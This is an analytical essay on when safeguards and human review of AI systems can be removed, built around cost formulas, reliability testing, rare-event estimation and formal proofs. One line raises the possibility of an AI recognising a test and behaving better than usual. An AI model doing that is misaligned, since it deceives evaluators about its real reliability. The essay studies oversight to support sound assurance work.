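Let p be the system's failure rate and H the average harm from a failure, in dollars. Without a safeguard, the expected loss per demand is pH. With one, the operator pays c for each check. A share f of correct actions also leads to a false alarm costing F, and the safeguard still misses a share m of the failures. Since nearly all actions are correct, the expected cost per demand is roughly c + fF + pmH. Setting this equal to pH gives the break-even failure rate:

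p* = (c + fF) / ((1 − m)H)

Suppose a check costs a tenth of a cent and a false alarm costs $2. The table shows how the break-even rate changes with the other values.

| Average harm per failure | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Break-even failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5% | 0.5% | 58 |
| $200 | 50% | 0.5% | 110 |
| $10,000 | 50% | 0.5% | 2.2 |
| $10,000 | 50% | 0.05% | 0.4 |
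| $10 million | 50% | 0.5% | 0.0022 |

The clerk fails 100 times per million requests. If each wrong refund costs $200, the clerk falls between the first two rows. A year of checks and false alarms costs about $11,000. A safeguard that misses 5% of the clerk's mistakes prevents $19,000 in losses, so the company should keep it. One that misses half prevents only $10,000, so the company would do slightly better without it. Removing a safeguard can therefore be reasonable at an ordinary level of reliability when each mistake costs little. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many AI applications need less assurance than safety-critical machines, so they might not object to removing the safeguard here.

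If each failure costs $10 million, a safeguard breaks even at a failure rate of 2.2 in a billion, close to the catastrophic failure rate regulators expect of airliners. Showing that an AI system is that reliable is a separate and much harder problem.

Because H is an average, rare disasters can account for most of it. If 999 failures in 1,000 cost $200 each and the other costs $10 million, the average is about $10,200, and the break-even rate falls from 110 per million to about 2 per million. An operator who estimates H from typical failures would remove the safeguard far too early.

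An operator that expects to pay only $10,000 towards a $10 million accident will calculate a break-even rate a thousand times too high, which is a good reason not to let operators make the decision alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that AI-based checkers be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Under the formula, this requirement seems stricter than necessary when false alarms do little harm. The clerk's safeguard raises 5,000 false alarms a year and stops 95 real mistakes, so it is right in fewer than 2% of the cases it blocks. It can still be worth having if a false alarm only delays a refund, but not if each one shuts down a power station.

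### What safeguards cost today

At the table's higher false-alarm rate, false alarms cost ten times as much as the checks. AI filters now raise fewer false alarms and need less computing. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The 2026 successor refuses far less traffic, and its developers report a fortyfold cut in computing compared with a baseline that ran a full classifier on every exchange.

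Better safeguards make exemptions harder to justify. In the $10,000 example, cutting false alarms from 0.5% to 0.05% lowers the break-even failure rate from 2.2 to 0.4 per million demands. A system that fails once per million demands would qualify for an exemption under the old filter but not under the new one.

Simple monitors can add even less overhead. Yang and Wang's monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the pedestrian detector needed, and it raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. But 100 drives are too few to rule out false alarms in up to about 3% of drives, so a daily commuter might still get one every few weeks.

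Human review costs far more. If a reviewer takes a minute per case and earns $30 an hour, each check costs 50 cents. Even if the reviewer catches half of the failures, the break-even rate in the $10,000 example rises to about 1 in 10,000. Inattentive review is even harder to justify, since at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the break-even rate would be nearly 4 in 10,000.

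Many users relax human approval without doing any such calculation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

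Users may be letting actions through out of sensible trust or out of complacency. The figures record how users behaved, not whether those actions were safe. Several hundred uneventful sessions are also weak evidence about a failure that happens once in 100,000 actions.

### Can a safeguard cause the accident?

The best argument for removing a safeguard is that it may cause accidents as well as prevent them. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Each additional guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may also be less watchful because they expect a colleague to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

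Safeguards can also cause failures in machines. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Yang and Wang warn that a false alarm could make a self-driving car brake suddenly on a clear road. Feng, McDonald and Zhang add that people who step in when the information is too complex for them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

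These dangers matter more as the system improves. Suppose a safeguard causes a $10 million accident once in a million demands. Counting that harm as a cost raises the break-even rate in the table's last row from 2.2 in a billion to about 2 in a million. When the stakes are this high, the price of the checks hardly matters, and an operator should mainly ask whether the safeguard prevents more accidents than it causes.

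Defenders of safeguards can reply that most of these problems are reasons to improve a safeguard rather than remove it. Automatic checks, unlike human reviewers, don't become less thorough because someone else is also checking. Designers can also choose responses that do little damage when they are wrong, such as holding a refund for an hour. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants use a milder protection system that acts before the emergency shutdown. It keeps the running plant within safe limits, so the disruptive shutdown is seldom needed. This reply is weaker where every available response is risky, as may be the case for an aircraft in flight. Removing the safeguard could then be safer if good evidence showed that it did more harm than the failures it prevented.

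Overconfidence in a safeguard needs a different remedy. Suppose the clerk's developers rely on a safeguard that misses 5% of mistakes and let the clerk's failure rate rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. About 100 wrong approvals a year would then get through, as many as the original clerk made with no safeguard. A certifier could prevent this by requiring the clerk to meet its target with the safeguard switched off. Meeting that requirement would not give the developers permission to remove the safeguard.

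A safeguard also reveals a system's errors, a benefit that the formula leaves out. The refund company knows about most of the clerk's wrong approvals because the safeguard stopped them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using run-time checks as early warnings that a system or its safety case has a problem. Customers seldom complain about a refund they should not have received, so without the safeguard the company would need regular audits to notice that the clerk was getting worse.

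## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

To support a certificate of no more than 1 wrong approval in 10,000, the AI clerk would have to decide about 30,000 test requests without a mistake. An operator who wants to remove the safeguard may need a much stronger result. At the break-even rates in the table above, with a safeguard that misses half of the mistakes, the clerk would have to decide about 1.4 million requests without a mistake if each mistake cost $10,000, and about 1.4 billion if each cost $10 million. Computers can run that many tests, but it is harder to judge all the answers and to find test requests that resemble those the clerk will get at work.

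### The rule of three

Let p be the clerk's failure rate, and suppose that its result on one request doesn't affect its result on the next. The chance that it handles n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 95% confidence, an assessor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is:

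p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 requests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not show that it is.

If the system fails once, the test has to be 58% longer than one with no failures, because the chance of at most one failure, (1 + np)e^(−np), doesn't drop to 5% until np is about 4.74. The last column of the table gives the cost of having people check every answer in a test with no failures, at the 50 cents per case used earlier for human review.

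| Failure rate to show | Requests needed with no failure | Requests needed with one failure | Cost of checking a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | $15,000 |
| 2.2 in a million | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | $680,000 |
| 2.2 in a billion | 1.4 billion | 2.2 billion | $680 million |

A test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A clerk with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would handle 30,000 requests without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000, some 28 times lower than the certified rate. A longer test that allows a few failures would reject fewer good systems.

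But the assessor has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose the clerk fails once in the 1.4 million requests, and its developer asks to continue to 2.2 million under the one-failure rule. If the assessor agrees, a clerk right at the limit can pass at either length, and its chance of getting the certificate rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

### A billion hours

An airliner's critical systems are each expected to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

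In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one such computer would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 computers running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

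Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed each fault they found. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight computer's target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the easy bugs early, and the rest take longer and longer to appear, as in Koopman's example of the system with 100,000 rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

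Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, 1,000 hours without failure imply an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must first observe a billion such hours. How to represent "no opinion" statistically is debatable, but Littlewood and Strigini note that no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours tested and the hours required.

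These results mostly concern machines that run in real time, such as flight controls. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in normal service. A computer that receives one input a day in service but can process ten a second in the laboratory could complete their test in about 16 months.

The clerk fits this exception fairly well, as do many AI systems that answer separate requests. If each decision takes a second, 1,000 copies of the clerk could decide 1.4 billion test requests in 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. In their view, the limit now often depends on whether assessors can trust the test equipment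 and the "oracle", which decides whether an answer is right.

The clerk's oracle would be human checkers, who would cost $680 million for the longest test in the table and would make mistakes. If they overlook a share m of the clerk's failures, the upper limit after a clean test becomes 3 / ((1 − m)n), so overlooking half of the failures doubles the number of requests required. If a forged receipt would fool the clerk and every checker, no number of requests will reveal the problem.

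Testers can avoid this by forging the receipts themselves, because then they know which receipts are fake without asking anyone. But their forgeries may be easier to spot than those of professional fraudsters.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

Assessors usually have some opinion of a system before they test it. They may have read the code, or seen the same team build similar software that worked. Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with test results. They begin with a "prior", which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the results. A prior chosen for convenience can make a system look very reliable after very little testing, and few assessors could defend every detail of their prior.

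Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed since about 2011, requires assessors to state only the beliefs they can justify. For example, an assessor might believe that a program has a 50% chance of containing no faults. The method then finds the least favourable result among all priors consistent with that belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general formula for finding this result.

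Take the few lines of code that stop the clerk from refunding more than a customer paid. Suppose the assessors have studied the code and put the chance that it is free of faults at θ, with no opinion about how often it would fail otherwise. After k demands without a failure, the formula gives the chance of another k without a failure as at least:

2√θ / (1 + √θ)

If θ is 50%, the answer is 83%. After a million clean demands, the worst case is that the code, if faulty, fails about once in 1.1 million demands. At that rate it could easily have survived the test by luck, but would probably fail during the next million demands. If θ is 90%, the answer rises to 97%, and if θ is 10%, it falls to 48%.

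The assessors can gradually claim more as the code runs without failure. With θ at 50%, they can claim no more than a 50% chance of a clean first million before they have seen the code run. After one clean million they can claim 83% for the next million, and after ten clean millions 97%. Claims about the distant future depend much more on the prior. After one clean million, the chance of ten more is at least 60%, compared with 9% for an assessor who began with no opinion. Nearly all of that difference comes from the belief that the code may be perfect.

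Nobody could reasonably hold that belief about the clerk, which is known to make mistakes. An assessor might instead claim a 50% chance that some future version fails less than once in a billion requests, which would hardly change the figures for the next million. But the assessor would need a reason for thinking so, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone understands current AI well enough to have one. If they are right, conservative Bayesian inference is more useful for assessing the simple safeguard than for assessing the AI that would run without it.

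The method is also sensitive to the assumption that tests are independent. An assessor learns little more from a thousand nearly identical refund requests than from one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the results may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can become less confident as tests without failures accumulate. This happens because one would also expect a very long run without failures from a mediocre system whose successes come in streaks.

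### A certificate for a black box

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems whose inner workings an assessor can't inspect. A regulator first publishes an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must cope with. The developer then tests whether the system meets that standard.

The paper's example is a camera system that brakes a car for pedestrians. The tester takes images in which the AI correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many random variations of each, adding glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For every variation, the tester records the AI's confidence in the wrong answer it rated highest. These scores often follow a bell curve, and the tail gives an estimate of how often the AI would choose a wrong answer. The tester averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin of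 error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

Levy and Perl set the acceptable rate at one in a billion per hour of driving. They say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample in advance, but they don't give the number. For a margin t and a permitted error α, the one-sided version requires ln(1/α) / (2t²) samples, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ for a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence. At the same confidence, the zero-failure rule requires ln(1/α) / p samples, where p is the acceptable rate, or about 4.6 × 10⁹. At a billion tests a second, the zero-failure test would take less than five seconds and the Hoeffding test about 73 years.

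Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it covers any quantity between 0 and 1, including ones that vary widely. The zero-failure rule requires fewer because a failure that almost never happens varies very little. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. But the shorter test can't directly replace theirs, because the tester would have to count real misclassifications instead of estimating them from a curve.

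The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is a bigger weakness than the sample size. In one check on a language model given text with typing errors, the method estimated that 94.44% of answers would stay the same, and the true figure was 94.61%. That is impressive for ordinary purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. A bell curve that fits most of the scores may be badly wrong about the extreme tail, where the failures are. Levy and Perl also warn that random variations can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that scores from language models often don't follow a bell curve.

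The test also starts from correctly classified images, so it leaves out pedestrians the AI fails to detect in an ordinary, undisturbed picture. In addition, an acceptable failure rate per hour has to be converted to a rate per picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if any one misread picture could cause an accident, the acceptable rate per picture would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

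Levy and Perl present the braking case as a proof of concept and don't claim to have certified a real car. Their requirement that a regulator publish the acceptable failure rate before testing begins would be worth keeping even with a different statistical method.

### Estimating failures that testers haven't seen

A developer may be able to learn about rare failures without waiting for one. Language models usually generate answers partly at random, so a question that gets a safe refusal in one test may get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the chance of a dangerous answer the question's "elicitation probability". Jones, Tong and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, or estimate it by asking the question many times.

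As a test set grows, its riskiest questions tend to become riskier in a regular way. The highest elicitation probabilities lie roughly along a straight line when plotted on suitable logarithmic scales. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to predict how risky the riskiest question in a much larger set would be.

They tried this on several 2024 versions of Claude, with questions about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. When they forecast the chance of at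 least one harmful answer in a large set, the typical error was a factor of about 20.

That is useful for a developer who wants to know whether a problem will appear after release, but it is too rough for most exemptions. In the $10,000 example, the break-even rate is 2.2 failures per million requests. A clerk that fails once in a million requests is well below that rate, and one that fails ten times as often is far above it.

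The forecasts also assume that future questions resemble the test questions and that users don't adapt their attempts to what the model does. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on sets at most a thousand times larger than the test. They think the forecasts would hold for billions of questions, but checking this would require the enormous test that the method is meant to avoid.

More recent methods make failures more frequent during testing, then adjust the estimate to account for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collects answers from that version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of harm of around 1 in 10,000 for a given question. A tester who sampled the original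 model directly would need 10,000 answers on average to see one harmful answer.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the model unaltered. The method pauses many answers partway through, uses signals from inside the model to estimate which are most likely to end in a failure, and directs more of the sampling to those. The paper reports better efficiency than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

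*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, the range that matters in safety-critical work. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if an event requires three steps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance once the previous one has happened, the event has a 1 in a billion chance, but testers can measure each step with a few thousand samples. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates, which matters because an estimate of zero would look almost perfectly accurate by ordinary measures.

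These methods can save much sampling, but several of them estimate the chance of failure on a chosen input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that its own approach uses a fixed input. The clerk's certificate covers all the requests that customers send, so the company must also know how common each kind of request is. The estimate will also miss any type of failure that the original model occasionally produces but the altered model never does.

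### Which tests count

The clerk's failure rate depends on its customers as well as its software. Suppose 1 request in 100 comes with a forged receipt, the clerk approves 1% of those, and it makes no other mistakes. It then fails once in 10,000 requests. If only 1 test request in 1,000 has a forged receipt, the clerk will appear ten times more reliable than it is. Littlewood and Strigini warn that assessors have no general method for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another.

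A company that knows its difficult cases can test them separately. If the clerk wrongly approved none of about 300 forged receipts, the company could be 95% confident that the clerk approves no more than 1% of forgeries. Without this separate test, it would need 30,000 ordinary requests. But relying on this smaller test requires knowing how many customers send forgeries, and the company still needs evidence about the other 99% of requests. Even a well-chosen test could mislead if the AI recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

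The assessor should also define failure before seeing any results. Suppose the clerk approves a refund one day after the deadline. If its developers can decide afterwards that this was a reasonable courtesy, they can report almost any test as free of failures.

The software must stay the same throughout the test. A repaired program is a new system, and the repair may have introduced a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini see little alternative to running the repaired program for a long time and watching for failures. Frequent updates therefore limit what a company can learn from experience. The clerk handles about 83,000 real requests a month, so if its developers replace the AI model every month, even a month without failures can't show that the current version fails less often than about once in 28,000 requests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle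 Software* (2026) describes attempts to carry evidence from one version to the next, but they depend on assumptions, such as that the new version is an improvement.

The company can gather much of its evidence while the safeguard is still running. Real requests are more representative than invented ones, and when the safeguard stops a wrong approval, the company can count the error against the clerk without losing any money. The company would also have to audit a sample of the approved refunds to find mistakes the safeguard missed.

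The same paper describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars that would fit this approach. Under "confidence bootstrapping", a developer starts with a small deployment, uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict how long it will run without a failure, and expands it as the failure-free record grows. The refund company might likewise lift the safeguard for refunds under €20 first and raise the limit over time. At a million requests a year, it would take about 17 months without a failure to show a failure rate of 2.2 in a million, and nearly 1,400 years to show 2.2 in a billion.

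## Can mathematical proof replace a check at run time?

A proof can replace a run-time check if someone can state exactly what the check is for, such as keeping a program out of other programs' memory. Operating-system researchers successfully replaced run-time checks with proofs in 1996. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input, so it doesn't need a sample of 1.4 billion requests. But it holds only while the real machine behaves as the proof assumes. For large AI models, nobody can yet state most of the important requirements precisely enough to prove them.

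### Programs that carry their own proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the rest of the computer. Other programs sometimes run small pieces of their own code inside it for speed, but a mistake there can crash the whole machine. One remedy is to check every memory access while the code runs. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, suggested that the code instead come with a proof that it doesn't need the checks, an approach they called proof-carrying code.

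In one example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each program. Each entry contains a tag and a number, and the program that owns it may change the number only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel's designer publishes these rules, written in formal logic, as a safety policy. The policy includes a precondition, which is what the kernel guarantees in return. Here, it guarantees that the program will receive the correct address of its own entry.

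A programmer then writes seven instructions that add one to the number and save the result unless the tag is zero. A software tool works through the instructions from last to first and collects a condition for every memory access. Together, the conditions form a single logical statement that whenever the precondition holds, the code may read the entry, and it may write the number if the tag isn't zero. A theorem prover finds a proof, and the programmer sends it along with the code. If the programmer had forgotten to test the tag, the statement would have required permission to write in every case, and no proof would exist.

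The kernel derives the logical statement again from the code it received and checks that the proof fits, so it doesn't have to trust the programmer or the prover. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be hard. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of code and approved this example in 1.4 milliseconds. If someone tampers with the code, the proof will almost certainly no longer fit, and any altered version that still passes is also safe. The kernel needs to check the code only once, however often the code runs.

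Necula and Lee measured how much time proofs saved when running packet filters, small programs that examine each message arriving from a network and pick out those an application needs. The standard method, which checked the filters as they ran, was about ten times slower than running filters with proofs. Filters with proofs also ran about 25% faster than filters with checks inserted into their code. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the standard method, and after 28,000 compared with inserted checks. On their university's network, that many packets would have arrived in about one second and half a minute, respectively.

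This is close to an ideal exemption because the kernel drops a safeguard only for one exact piece of code, on evidence that the kernel itself has checked, and any new version needs a new proof. But the exemption covers only the properties specified in the policy, and a filter with a valid proof can still pick out the wrong packets.

### Singularity and Spectre

Microsoft researchers built an experimental operating system, Singularity, on a related idea. Most operating systems use the processor's hardware to keep programs out of each other's memory. Singularity accepted only programs written in languages whose rules prevent such access, and it checked that a program followed most of those rules before running it. A few checks, such as whether a position in a list exists, still happened while the program ran. Singularity could then turn off the hardware protection.

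*Deconstructing Process Isolation* (Aiken, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2006) measured the saving by turning the hardware protection back on. A test that read many files, and so sent many messages between programs, needed 33% more processor time. A test that mostly did its own calculations needed only about 2.5% more. The checks that stayed in the code added just under 5% in both tests, which was more than the hardware protection added in the second.

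Aiken and colleagues worried about mistakes in their compiler, the complex program that translated and verified the code, so they kept hardware protection available as defence in depth. They expected it to become "less and less necessary" as verification improved.

In 2018, researchers disclosed a family of attacks called Spectre that exploit how processors save time. When a program checks whether a position in a list exists, the processor predicts the answer and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. By timing later reads, a malicious program can work out what the processor fetched. The program can therefore follow every rule of its language and still obtain data that those rules should have protected.

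In *Spectre is here to stay*, McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. They concluded that hostile code could read everything in the memory it shared with other code, and that no known software fix was complete. Using code in a web page, they could extract more than 10 bytes a second, enough to copy a password in a few seconds. One fix made a standard test run 2.8 times slower and still blocked only one kind of attack. They proved another fix correct for their mathematical model of a processor, but it also blocked only one kind of attack. A Chrome engineer once accidentally removed some of the protections while trying to make the code faster.

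Spectre disproved the assumption that code with no permission to read a secret could not learn it. It did not expose an error in the earlier proofs, because Necula and Lee had openly left the cache and timing out of their model. That was reasonable in 1996, when these details seemed irrelevant to the task. The part of their guarantee about writing to memory still holds, since Spectre lets an attacker read data but not change it.

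Browser makers responded by putting more hardware protection between websites. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) announced that Chrome had turned on Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes, by default for desktop users. The change increased Chrome's memory use by 10% to 13%, according to eWeek's *Google Makes ‘Site Isolation’ the Default Setting in Chrome Browser*. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) describes a similar change to Firefox. Separate processes aren't a perfect defence either. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) lists them among the protections whose assumptions the attacks violate.

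Mozilla began its project in April 2018 and started releasing the result only three years later (The Hacker News, 2021). A Singularity administrator, by contrast, could have restored hardware protection by changing a setting. A regulator who grants an exemption based on a proof should therefore ask how quickly the operator could restore the safeguard, since the next flaw like Spectre may also come from something the proof left out.

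### The check that Ariane 5 left out

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that engineers had analysed the rocket's guidance software and decided it did not need a particular run-time check.

The software converted some numbers from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format that can't hold anything above 32,767. A larger number would cause an error and stop the guidance computer. The engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected four of them but not the other three, because the computer was supposed to use no more than 80% of its capacity and each check added to its workload. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

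One of the three was the "horizontal bias", which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software came from Ariane 4, where this number had always stayed small enough. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The backup guidance computer was running the same software and stopped first. The active one stopped a fraction of a second later and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart. The calculation that caused the failure was useful only before launch, but it had kept running because of an old Ariane 4 requirement.

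The engineers' conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, but possibly by luck, since the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that they used trajectory data to reach it. The companies and agencies involved then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance system's specification, so nobody tested the system against it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have revealed the problem.

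A formal proof might not have saved the rocket. To prove that the number always fits, an engineer must assume a maximum horizontal speed, and a proof based on Ariane 4's speed would have been valid but irrelevant to Ariane 5. However, the proof would have listed that assumption as a precondition, which anyone reusing the software could have checked against the new trajectory. The engineers' reasoning was recorded among so many other documents that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. The Board recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software and state every restriction on its use.

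Detecting that the number was too large wasn't enough either, because the guidance computer's specification required it to shut down after any such error. Shutting down makes sense if one computer has a random hardware fault and a working backup can take over, but not if both computers share a design fault. The Board wanted the computers to keep sending their best estimates.

### What can be proved about a neural network?

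A trained neural network is a fixed series of calculations, so a mathematician can prove things about it. Many such proofs concern certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input can't change the network's answer. For a network f and an input x, a certificate with radius r guarantees that:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here x′ is the altered input and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. The guarantee applies to one input at a time and doesn't establish that the answer is right. A network may be certified as robust on an image in which it mistakes a pedestrian for a statue.

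To find such a proof, a program called a verifier starts with the range of values each input could take and calculates the range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the network's answer is above the highest possible score for any other, the answer can't change. But the calculated ranges are often too wide to show this. Suppose two neurons output the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will calculate a range of −1 to 1. When the ranges are too wide, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each. In many networks each neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the work can grow exponentially.

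Verifiers can also prove that small networks follow real safety rules. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined networks of 300 neurons each that advise drones on avoiding collisions. They proved that networks follow rules such as never advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching. They could state this rule in exact terms because the networks have only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed.

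Verifiers now handle much larger networks, though usually for simpler properties. For an image classifier, the typical question is whether tiny changes to one picture can change the answer. The benchmarks for VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, range from those collision-avoidance networks, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers (parameters) each, to image classifiers with millions. One of the largest, VGG16, has about 138 million parameters, while the largest open language models have around a trillion.

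Randomized smoothing works on larger networks because it doesn't look inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented the standard version in 2019. The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. That answer can't change as long as the alteration to the input is smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

In this formula, σ is the strength of the noise, pA is a lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB is an upper limit on the chance that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The tester adds noise with exactly this bell-curve shape, so the method doesn't need to assume, as Levy and Perl's does, that the network's scores follow a bell curve.

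If σ is 0.25 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and pA and pB are 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.58. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that covers a change to every colour value of less than half a step out of 255. A sticker of 10 by 10 pixels that changed each colour value by half its range would make a change of 8.7, fifteen times the certified radius. On a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

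The tester must estimate pA by running the network on noisy copies of each picture, up to 100,000 in that study, so the certificate depends on statistics as well as a theorem. The guarantee covers the majority vote over the network's outputs on noisy copies, not the network alone. An operator relying on it must therefore take this vote for every input, which adds work at run time.

Neither method would help much with the AI clerk. Nobody can prove from the clerk's calculations that a receipt is genuine, because that depends on what happened in the shop. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid is easy to state, but current verifiers cannot prove that a large model always obeys it. It is much easier to prove that a simple safeguard outside the model enforces the rule, but that is a reason to keep the safeguard.

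### When a valid proof describes a different system

A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and somebody has to establish that the description matches the system in use. Spectre attacks exploited processor behavior that such descriptions typically left out, and Ariane 5 failed because software reused from Ariane 4 relied on assumptions that didn't hold on the new rocket's trajectory.

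Rounding errors can invalidate a proof about a neural network. Some verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them after each step. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard used these errors to find altered images that fooled networks a verifier had certified as robust. Developers also often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically cover the compressed version.

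An assessor can allow for such mismatches by treating the proof as strong but not conclusive evidence that the system is free of faults. An assessor who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that some assumption behind the proof is false would put the probability that the system has no faults at 99.9%. After a million demands without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference would then give at least a 99.97% chance of another million without one. Testing is still useful after a proof because it can reveal a false assumption that rechecking the mathematics would not find.

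### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending proof to powerful AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

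For an AI that manages an electricity grid, the world model would cover demand, weather and the physics of the power lines. The specification might allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of overloading a line. Before the AI could carry out a switching plan, the verifier would have to prove that the plan stayed within that limit.

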